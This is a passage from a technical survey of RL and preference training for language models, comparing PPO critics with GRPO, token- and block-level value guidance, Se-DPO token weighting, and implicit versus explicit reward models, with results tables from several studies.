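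| Base model and test | PPO | GRPO | PPO with sparse critic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, general reasoning | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, general reasoning | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

The gain over PPO is much smaller for the larger model. With three random points, the 4B model scored only 36.6% in maths, less than with ordinary PPO, so using fewer points is not enough, and their placement seems to matter more. Including the point near the end raised accuracy from 44.1% to 45.6% and greatly reduced repetition.

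Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, made several smaller repairs:

- They restricted the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards.
- They stopped rescaling advantages in each batch. True advantages shrink as the model approaches its best performance, and rescaling then magnifies the noise.
- They replaced PPO's limit on the ratio of probabilities with a limit on the change in probability.
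- In some runs, they showed the critic the reference answer, which the language model never saw.

They also found that explained variance can be meaningless. When the critic's targets included its own predictions, the measure approached 1 while training remained unstable.

Their method, with one response per prompt, beat Dr. GRPO with 16 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The two methods were about equal on the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. On open-ended prompts, where a judge scored responses against written criteria, their method learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up. Both methods used the same total number of responses, so the comparison doesn't account for the computation and memory that the critic needs.

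Training a critic from scratch remains difficult. *S3AC* (2026) points out that the untrained model produces few long, correct responses for the critic to learn from, and that the critic's new output layer can dominate its early updates.

### When a critic is worth its cost

In November 2026, Wei and colleagues reported that the better method depends on batch size, the number of responses used for each update. They model how closely an update's direction matches the true gradient, the direction that would raise the expected reward fastest. For a batch of size B, the expected cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are identical, is approximately

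c / √(1 + ν/B).

Here c is the similarity that an unlimited batch would reach, and ν measures noise. A critic can lower ν, but its errors can also lower c. If, for illustration, PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 0.95 and ν = 1,000, then a batch of 100 responses gives a similarity of 0.57 for PPO and 0.29 for GRPO. With 10,000 responses, the similarities are 0.80 and 0.91. They are equal at about 2,100 responses.

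Wei and colleagues' training runs followed the same pattern. On maths problems with Qwen2.5-3B, the best PPO version led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every PPO version at 1,024 and 4,096. When they trained Qwen3.5-4B as an agent for computer-terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, but all methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048.

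The critic's extra computation was worthwhile only at smaller batch sizes. In the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation. The critics had been pretrained and could see reference answers or grading tests, which favours PPO in the comparison. The terminal results come from one training run per setting.

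The finding helps reconcile the earlier papers, most of which compared methods at a single batch size. It also suggests that critics will be more useful for long agent tasks, where each attempt takes a lot of compute and GRPO needs larger batches to match their performance. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from assigning credit within a response. In simulated control tasks, using the critic only as a baseline (λ_GAE = 1) did almost as well as the mildest use of its predictions as targets.

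### Training on blocks of tokens

An advantage can also apply to a block of tokens. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun et al., 2024) divides each finished response into macro actions, typically of a few tokens each. The critic's values give one advantage per macro action, which PPO uses to adjust the joint probability of that macro action's tokens. Unlike block-level selection, this method does not choose among alternative blocks.

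If each block of n tokens is one decision, a response of T tokens has T/n decisions, so each is fewer steps from the reward. At λ_GAE = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.006. With five-token blocks, the same reward is 20 decisions away and has a weight of 0.36. Token-level training with λ_GAE = 0.99 gives almost the same weight, so some of the benefit may be available without blocks.

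Most of the experiments by Chai and colleagues concern preferences. Macro actions raised the average reward for Gemma-7B's summaries from 1.90 to 2.47 and for its dialogue from 1.05 to 1.24, and training reached PPO's reward 1.7 to 2 times faster. People preferred the macro-action summaries to PPO's 74% of the time for Gemma-2B and 69% for Gemma-7B. The figures for dialogue were only 52% and 56%, which could be due to chance with 50 comparisons each.

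On programming problems, where tests determine the reward, the success rate rose from 7.0% to 9.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 4.9% to 5.5% for the 2-billion-parameter model.

All the block lengths tested earned higher reward than single tokens. Treating the whole summary as one action earned the highest reward, so a high score did not require distinguishing between parts of a summary. But in GPT-4's evaluation, five-token blocks gave the best balance of relevance, coherence and consistency. The reward model's scores may not have reflected some loss of quality with longer blocks.

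Later work applies similar ideas to long reasoning. Wei and colleagues describe two such methods. Segmental advantage estimation uses the critic's predictions as targets only at segment boundaries, and SPPO uses one predicted value for the whole response. VinePPO's reasoning steps are also blocks.

### Implicit scores as rewards

A DPO-tuned model can supply rewards for individual tokens. Reinforced Token Optimization (Zhong et al.), a method for preference data, first tunes a model with DPO. It then runs PPO, using each token's scaled log-probability ratio as a reward along with the usual reward for the complete response.

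If the DPO model were exact, each token score would be the change in soft value. In the example with A and B, A would earn an immediate reward of −0.14 and B would earn +0.09. Rewards of this form are potential-based shaping, which leaves every true advantage unchanged. Early in training, B's remaining rewards average −0.33 because the model still fails half the time after B. B's total is therefore −0.24, and the exact advantage still favours A.

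Any improvement must have another source. The immediate rewards may make the critic's task easier, because with exact scores the critic's target at the optimum is zero for every prefix. The DPO model may also have learned something from the preference data that the reward model missed. If the two models' rewards conflict, PPO optimises a mixture of them.

PRIME applies implicit rewards to problems with checkable answers and updates its scorer, an implicit process reward model, during training. In each round, the language model writes solutions, a checker marks them, and the scorer learns from those marks. The language model's update then uses both the scorer's token scores and the correctness reward. If the scorer were frozen, the language model's text would differ more and more from the scorer's training data, and training could exploit the scorer's errors.

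However, updating the scorer does not make it a critic, because its ratio still describes what happens when the reference model finishes the response. Once the model in the example follows B with the good token 98% of the time, that token's true advantage is only 0.02 before the KL penalty, but an exact implicit score is still 0.17.

### Giving tokens different weights in DPO

Preference training can also use token scores without PPO. Ordinary DPO adds up the implicit rewards of all tokens with equal weight. TDPO adds a loss term that compares how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the reference model's along the preferred and rejected responses. SePO scores tokens with a separate DPO-tuned model, then trains only on high-scoring tokens in preferred responses and low-scoring tokens in rejected ones.

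*Se-DPO*, from August 2026, recalculates the weights throughout training. If r̂_t is a token's implicit reward and c_t its weight, the loss is

−ln σ( Σ c_t · r̂_t for the preferred response − Σ c_t · r̂_t for the rejected one ).

In the paper's derivation, the weights that minimise noise in this difference, for a fixed total signal, are proportional to the size of a token's true reward divided by the variance of its estimate. A token with twice the reward of another should get twice the weight if both estimates have the same variance, but half the weight if its variance is four times as large. Neither the true reward nor the variance can be observed, so Se-DPO trains a small network to set the weights from the size of r̂_t and the reference model's entropy, and scales them to average 1 in each response.

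The tokens with the largest implicit rewards early in DPO training overlapped by only 56% with those at the end. For the weights that Se-DPO learned, the overlap in the top fifth was 33.6%, compared with 20% expected by chance. Some change is inevitable because the tuned model starts out identical to its reference, so every implicit reward starts at zero.

The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, another test of chat responses. PairRM and ArmoRM are the reward models that labelled the preference pairs. The two smaller models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

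| Model and labels | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: fixed weights | AlpacaEval 2: Se-DPO | MT-Bench: DPO | MT-Bench: Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7% | 42.3% | 47.2% | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6% | 30.1% | 34.2% | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8% | 41.2% | 44.4% | 8.0 | 7.9 |

Se-DPO improves every AlpacaEval result but clearly lowers the 8B model's MT-Bench scores. The 8B model writes longer responses when trained with Se-DPO than with DPO, but it still scores much higher on AlpacaEval after a correction for length.

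The comparison with fixed weights is less convincing than it looks because those weights come from the end of a short warm-up, when the implicit rewards are still mostly noise. A stronger test would take fixed weights from a fully trained DPO model. TGDPO, which uses a separate teacher model, beat the fixed weights in all four settings and also beat Se-DPO on Llama-3.2-3B, where it scored 35.8%.

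Token weights computed from the model being trained may also reinforce what it has already learned. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*. They object to methods for training models to describe images that give more weight to words that already depend strongly on the image, so details the model overlooks receive little training. Their alternative compares the model's predictions for a clear and a blurred image. In preferred responses, it gives extra weight to words that the model seems to be guessing from the surrounding text. Se-DPO could have a similar weakness, because a token whose probability has barely changed has a small implicit reward even if the preference depended on it.

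## Implicit and explicit value functions compared on the same tasks

Most experiments so far test one kind of value function at a time, so differences between their results also reflect different models, rewards and prompts. Liu and colleagues tried both kinds at both the token and block levels in their 2024 work on integrated value guidance. They concluded that implicit functions work better on tokens and explicit ones on blocks, and designed a method that uses each at the level where it works better.

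### Integrated value guidance

The method is a block-level beam search. The base model generates each block with token-level guidance from the log-probability ratio between a DPO-tuned model and its reference, and an explicit scorer trained with FUDGE's regression ranks the finished blocks. Weak-to-strong search is the same except that it uses no token-level guidance and ranks blocks by the log-probability ratio.

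The first tests reused the film-review and summary tasks from weak-to-strong search, with the same kind of artificial preferences. Both value functions started from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and learned from the same preferences. They steered larger GPT-2 models, with 345 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 test prompts.

When used to choose blocks, the explicit scorer raised the reward considerably on both tasks, and the implicit function raised it less. At the token level, the implicit function clearly improved the reviews, but the explicit scorer had little effect. Combining the two gave the highest reward on both tasks, ahead of best-of-16. The combination's figures come from the best of four guidance strengths, which gives it some advantage over methods with no strength to tune.

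Liu and colleagues say this happens because a single word can decide a review's tone. That explains why token guidance suits reviews, but not why the explicit scorer failed to choose the right words.

### Results on AlpacaEval 2.0

The larger test used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0 and two sets of guides. Under Tulu guidance, the implicit function compared the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 before and after DPO, and the explicit function came from a Llama 3 reward model. Under Ultra guidance, both functions started from Llama-2-7B and were trained on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. Block search kept two prefixes and extended each in two ways, 30 tokens at a time. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, in percent.

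| Guides and base model | No guidance | Implicit tokens | Implicit blocks | Explicit blocks | Implicit tokens, implicit blocks | Implicit tokens, explicit blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.04 | 10.09 | 11.96 | 13.76 | 11.76 | 16.46 |
| Tulu, Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.93 | 16.07 | 18.57 | 19.32 | 17.38 | 20.72 |
| Tulu, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.51 | 19.62 | 22.77 | 27.50 | 20.47 | 26.51 |
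| Tulu, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 25.58 | 25.32 | 28.62 | 32.49 | 27.67 | 33.75 |
| Ultra, Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.04 | 11.53 | 12.36 | 13.31 | 13.58 | 15.92 |
| Ultra, Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.93 | 17.85 | 18.20 | 19.82 | 19.21 | 21.69 |
| Ultra, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.51 | 19.64 | 22.78 | 26.78 | 21.71 | 26.46 |
| Ultra, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 25.58 | 25.11 | 28.76 | 31.57 | 29.92 | 29.99 |

The explicit scorer chose blocks better than the implicit function in all eight rows. Under Tulu guidance, its average lead of 2.8 points could come from its newer starting model. Under Ultra guidance, where both functions started from the same model, the lead was still 2.3 points. Even there, the explicit scorer learns from a reward model's numerical scores, while DPO learns only from which response won.

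The scorer matters about as much as the search. Picking the best of four complete responses with the explicit scorer matched or beat implicit block search in seven of the eight rows, although it makes only one choice per response.

The evidence for implicit token-level guidance is much weaker. Used alone, it changed the win rate by between −0.9 and +1.5 points, with an average of +0.1. Two reward models scored the guided responses higher than the unguided ones in every row, but the gains were small. The average gain on UltraRM-13B, one of the two, was 0.24, compared with 1.06 for explicit block search.

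Adding implicit token guidance to explicit block search raised the win rate in five of the eight results. All four Llama-2 results improved, by 1.4 to 2.7 points. Mistral's win rate fell with both sets of guides, while Mixtral's rose by 1.3 points with one set and fell by 1.6 with the other. The combination may work better for the Llama-2 family because Liu and colleagues chose the guidance strength using Llama-2-7B-chat and the implicit guides are Llama 2 models.

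The abstract highlights the combination's gains on Mistral, from 19.51 to 26.51, and on Mixtral, by 8.2 points to 33.75. Explicit block search alone took Mistral to 27.50 and accounts for 6.9 points of Mixtral's rise. Without the correction for length, the combination beats block search in seven rows, so some of its apparent advantage comes from longer responses. With 805 prompts, a 20% win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so most differences between the two methods are too small to be conclusive on their own.

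Under Tulu guidance, token guidance raised scores by 1.1 points on average when the explicit scorer chose the blocks and lowered them by 1.2 when the implicit function did. Perhaps a second scorer can discard blocks in which the token guide went wrong, while the same function gives its own mistakes high scores. This is only a guess, because under Ultra guidance token guidance added about 0.6 points in both cases.

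### The collapse of explicit guidance on tokens

Because of the scores from Starling-RM-34B, the other reward model, Liu and colleagues did not submit the responses from explicit token guidance to GPT-4 Turbo. Higher scores are better.

| Base model | No guidance | Implicit tokens, Tulu | Explicit tokens, Tulu | Implicit tokens, Ultra | Explicit tokens, Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | −5.83 | −5.68 | −5.82 | −5.64 | −5.81 |
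| Llama-2-70B-chat | −5.61 | −5.47 | −5.57 | −5.49 | −5.62 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −5.72 | −5.64 | −11.12 | −5.62 | −7.36 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | −5.67 | −5.55 | −8.85 | −5.59 | −5.78 |

Explicit guidance scored −11.12 on Mistral, far worse than all the other methods, which scored between −5.0 and −5.9. On the Llama-2 models it had almost no effect. The strength of both explicit and implicit guidance was chosen from tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, and a weaker setting might have prevented the poor result on Mistral.

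The same scorers that ruined Mistral's text when used token by token worked very well for selecting blocks, so they must contain useful information about Mistral's responses. One likely reason is that block selection can only choose among passages the base model wrote, which are nearly always fluent. Token-level guidance can produce text that the base model would never write, and a scorer trained on ordinary responses may rate such text highly.

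The collapse is not typical of explicit scorers. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of regression to steer two base models at every token, and both improved. Liu and colleagues sampled from the 50 most likely tokens instead of the top ten, which makes it easier for a faulty score to promote an unsuitable token. Hu and colleagues did not include an implicit function in their comparison, so their results show that explicit token guidance can work but not whether it works better than implicit guidance.

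### Costs and limits

Liu and colleagues timed the methods on one example with Llama-2-70B-chat. Implicit token guidance was considerably slower than explicit block search, because the two guide models run at every token while the scorer runs once every 30 tokens. They conclude that block search alone may be more efficient in practice.

This order holds for waiting time but reverses for total computation when the base model is this large. The two 7-billion-parameter guides add about 20% to the computation per token, while block search generates four blocks for every one in the final response. Generating the blocks in parallel avoids most of the extra waiting time, but the added computation would slow a service that already runs its hardware at full capacity.

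They acknowledge that they tested only DPO and FUDGE as training methods and have no theory to explain the difference between implicit and explicit value functions. A later consistency result by Rohatgi and colleagues partly explains the difference at the token level, but it doesn't address why explicit scorers choose blocks better.

### How wording affects an implicit reward

A possible reason comes from research on reward models. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared explicit and implicit reward models built from the same language model, with the same preference pairs and the same loss. The two differ only in how they turn the network's output into a reward. The implicit model's reward is the scaled log-probability ratio, and the explicit model's is

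r(x, y) = u · h(x, y).

Here h(x, y) is the hidden representation, a list of numbers that the network computes from the text, and u is a list of learned weights. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden representations.

The argument follows a single training step and asks how it changes the reward of some other response. To keep the mathematics simple, it treats h as fixed. For the explicit model, a step on a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l changes the reward of a new response y′ to a prompt x′ in proportion to

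h(x′, y′) · ( h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l) ).

The new response gains reward if its representation is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's, and its exact words affect the reward only through that representation.

The exact wording of responses directly affects the implicit model. Suppose the response is one token, and the training data labels "Yes" as preferred to "No". A training step raises the logit of "Yes" by 1, lowers that of "No" by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged.

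| | "Yes" | "No" | "Sure" | "Nope" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Probability after | 78% | 4% | 12% | 6% |
| Change in log-probability | +0.45 | −1.55 | −0.55 | −0.55 |

When training raises the probability of "Yes", the implicit reward of "Sure" falls, even though the two words mean the same thing, because probabilities must sum to one. It falls by exactly as much as the reward of "Nope", so the model doesn't learn which of "Sure" and "Nope" is better. Razin and colleagues prove that in this one-token setting, an implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training lasts. An explicit model can rank "Sure" above "Nope" if the representation of "Sure" is close enough to that of "Yes".

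In longer responses, the change in a new response's implicit reward is a sum over every pair of positions in the old and new responses. Where the tokens match, similar contexts push the new response's reward in the same direction as the old one's. Where the tokens differ but each could have appeared in the other's place, they can push it in the opposite direction. A paraphrase of a preferred response can therefore get a lower reward than a paraphrase of a rejected one.

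In a small experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The training data used four handwritten responses that agreed, all preferred, and four that disagreed. Averaged over four language models, explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so training had reversed their ranking. Having only eight distinct responses to learn from makes this failure likely, and it should be milder on real data.

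### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and another on RewardMATH, a dataset of maths solutions. The reworded test responses were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish for the chat models, and came from another maths dataset for the maths models. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly.

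| Training data and test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat, tested on maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths, same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths, other maths data | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths, tested on chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row supports the theory most clearly, since the implicit models' accuracy falls almost to chance even though the subject stays the same. The chat results are less clear, because the explicit models remain more accurate after rewording but lose 8.7 points, while the implicit models lose only 4.4. Razin and colleagues attribute the implicit models' low starting accuracy to the same sensitivity to wording, because even held-out responses from the same dataset express familiar content in new words. The theory predicts only that the explicit models should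 lose their advantage on maths and code, so it does not explain why the chat-trained implicit models did ten points better there.

An earlier study, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), found the two kinds about equally accurate on held-out data from the training dataset. On data from other sources, explicit models were more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit models' accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 at worst. Those sources were all chat, question answering or summaries, so in the terms used by Razin and colleagues, they changed the wording and style more than the subject. The two studies therefore agree that explicit models do better under such changes, but they conflict on held-out data from the same dataset. Lin and colleagues used a lower learning rate and an extra pass over the data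 for the implicit models, which may have helped those models match the explicit ones.

Lin and colleagues also measured how the choice of explicit or implicit reward affects later training. They tuned Gemma-2B with DPO, had it write new responses, labeled these with a reward model, and tuned it again. After two rounds, its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with an explicit reward model and to 11.1% with DPO's implicit reward.

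A reward that ranks text less accurately does not always produce a weaker language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* tested models tuned on Reddit summaries by having them summarise news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, against 26% for a model trained with PPO and an explicit reward. Lin and colleagues made the same move from Reddit to news but measured how well the rewards ranked existing text, and there the explicit reward was more accurate. PPO's result also depends on how well it optimised its reward, and poor optimisation could outweigh an advantage in ranking.

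### Does an implicit model have to learn to write?

Other researchers had proposed a different explanation for the gap. Raising a response's implicit reward means making the model more likely to write it, and writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one. If an implicit reward model had to learn to do both, it should do worse than an explicit one on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

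Razin and colleagues prove that a model can rank every correct response above every incorrect one and still almost never produce a correct response. The tuned model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most e^(δ/η). If the reference model succeeds once in a trillion attempts and δ/η is 5, the tuned model can achieve this while succeeding at most about 148 times in a trillion.

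They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. A proposed cycle is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Reward models based on Pythia-1B learned to tell real cycles from false ones. On new networks, the implicit model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%. But the implicit model generated no correct cycles itself, even for the networks it had trained on. This also fits the earlier finding by Yuan and colleagues that implicit scorers ranked maths solutions well while becoming worse at solving the problems.

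Explicit models kept their advantage in two further checks. In one, they had to use the representations of all the tokens in a response instead of only the last. In the other, the implicit models' reward omitted the reference model.

### From finished responses to prefixes

These studies of generalisation test how models rank finished responses, while guidance depends on scores for unfinished ones. Sensitivity to wording should affect both, since an implicit prefix score is computed from the same token probabilities as the score for a finished response. But we can't infer how a reward model scores unfinished responses from its accuracy on finished ones.

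*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) compared three kinds of model trained on the same dataset of preference pairs. The first was an ordinary explicit reward model, whose loss uses only the score at the last token. The second was an implicit model tuned with DPO. The third was an explicit model with two extra loss terms. One term pulls each prefix's score towards the final score, as in FUDGE, and the other pulls it towards the score one token later. Each model then ranked the responses in held-out pairs, first using the complete responses and then using only the first half of each.

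| Base model | Complete: ordinary explicit | Complete: implicit | Complete: prefix-trained explicit | Half: ordinary explicit | Half: implicit | Half: prefix-trained explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.9% | 78.2% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 73.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5% | 79.8% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 75.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.3% | 83.3% | 89.7% | 50.4% | 78.0% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3% | 83.0% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
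| Qwen3-14B | 93.2% | 83.4% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 79.7% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.5% | 82.6% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 78.3% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 84.4% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 79.8% | 84.7% |

The ordinary explicit models are the most accurate, or nearly so, on complete responses, but most of them do little better than guessing on half responses. Their training does not constrain the scores they give before a response ends. The implicit models lose only four or five points on half responses, because the reward of a complete response is the sum of its token scores, including those from the first half.

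When trained on prefixes, the implicit models are far ahead on the two smallest base models, while the explicit ones lead by five to eleven points on the two largest and on Llama. Size may not fully explain this difference, because the 14B and 32B models used half the batch size and so received twice as many updates.

The same pattern appears on RewardBench 2, a separate test with complete responses. The implicit model scored higher than the ordinary explicit one on Qwen3-0.6B (35.5 to 22.4) but lower on Qwen3-32B (52.0 to 73.4). The weakness Razin and Lin found may therefore be larger in models bigger than those they tested.

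Ranking two halves is still easier than guiding a model, because the halves share only a prompt and one may be visibly worse throughout. Token-level guidance requires comparing continuations that differ in a single word. The second halves are also fixed text from the dataset, so the test does not measure how well a score predicts what a particular base model would write next.

ProcessBench tests whether a model can locate the first wrong step in a maths solution, which requires finer distinctions. Nikulkov's prefix-trained explicit model, retrained on maths, had an average F1 of 44.9, and the implicit models from Yuan and colleagues had 43.2 and 42.8. All three started from Llama 3.1 8B and used the same maths data, so the two kinds perform nearly equally on this task.

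Gao and colleagues found larger differences with Q-RM, an explicit model trained on pairs of solutions. It beat a DPO-tuned implicit model on ProcessBench by 10.4 points for Qwen3-0.6B, 2.9 for Qwen3-8B and 5.8 for Llama-3.2-3B, and tied with it for Llama-3.2-1B. When choosing among complete solutions, the two scored within a point of each other on all four base models. But when Gao and colleagues trained the implicit model's log-ratio on every prefix, it beat Q-RM at locating errors by 0.3 to 6.7 points on every base model. Much of the implicit model's disadvantage therefore came from its training target, not from its use of a log-ratio.

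The better target also helped when the scores served as rewards for training Qwen3-8B. GRPO with correctness rewards alone averaged 33.5% on five maths tests. Adding token rewards from the DPO-tuned model raised the average to 34.3%, and using rewards from the prefix-trained log-ratio instead raised it to 36.3%. Training with Q-RM reached 33.4%, but with a different algorithm, so that result is little evidence about explicit scores in general.

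A log-ratio scores every possible next token in one pass, so Gao and colleagues could also adjust likely tokens that the model had not sampled. This brought Qwen3-8B to 37.7%, but added only 0.1 to 0.4 points for the other three base models.
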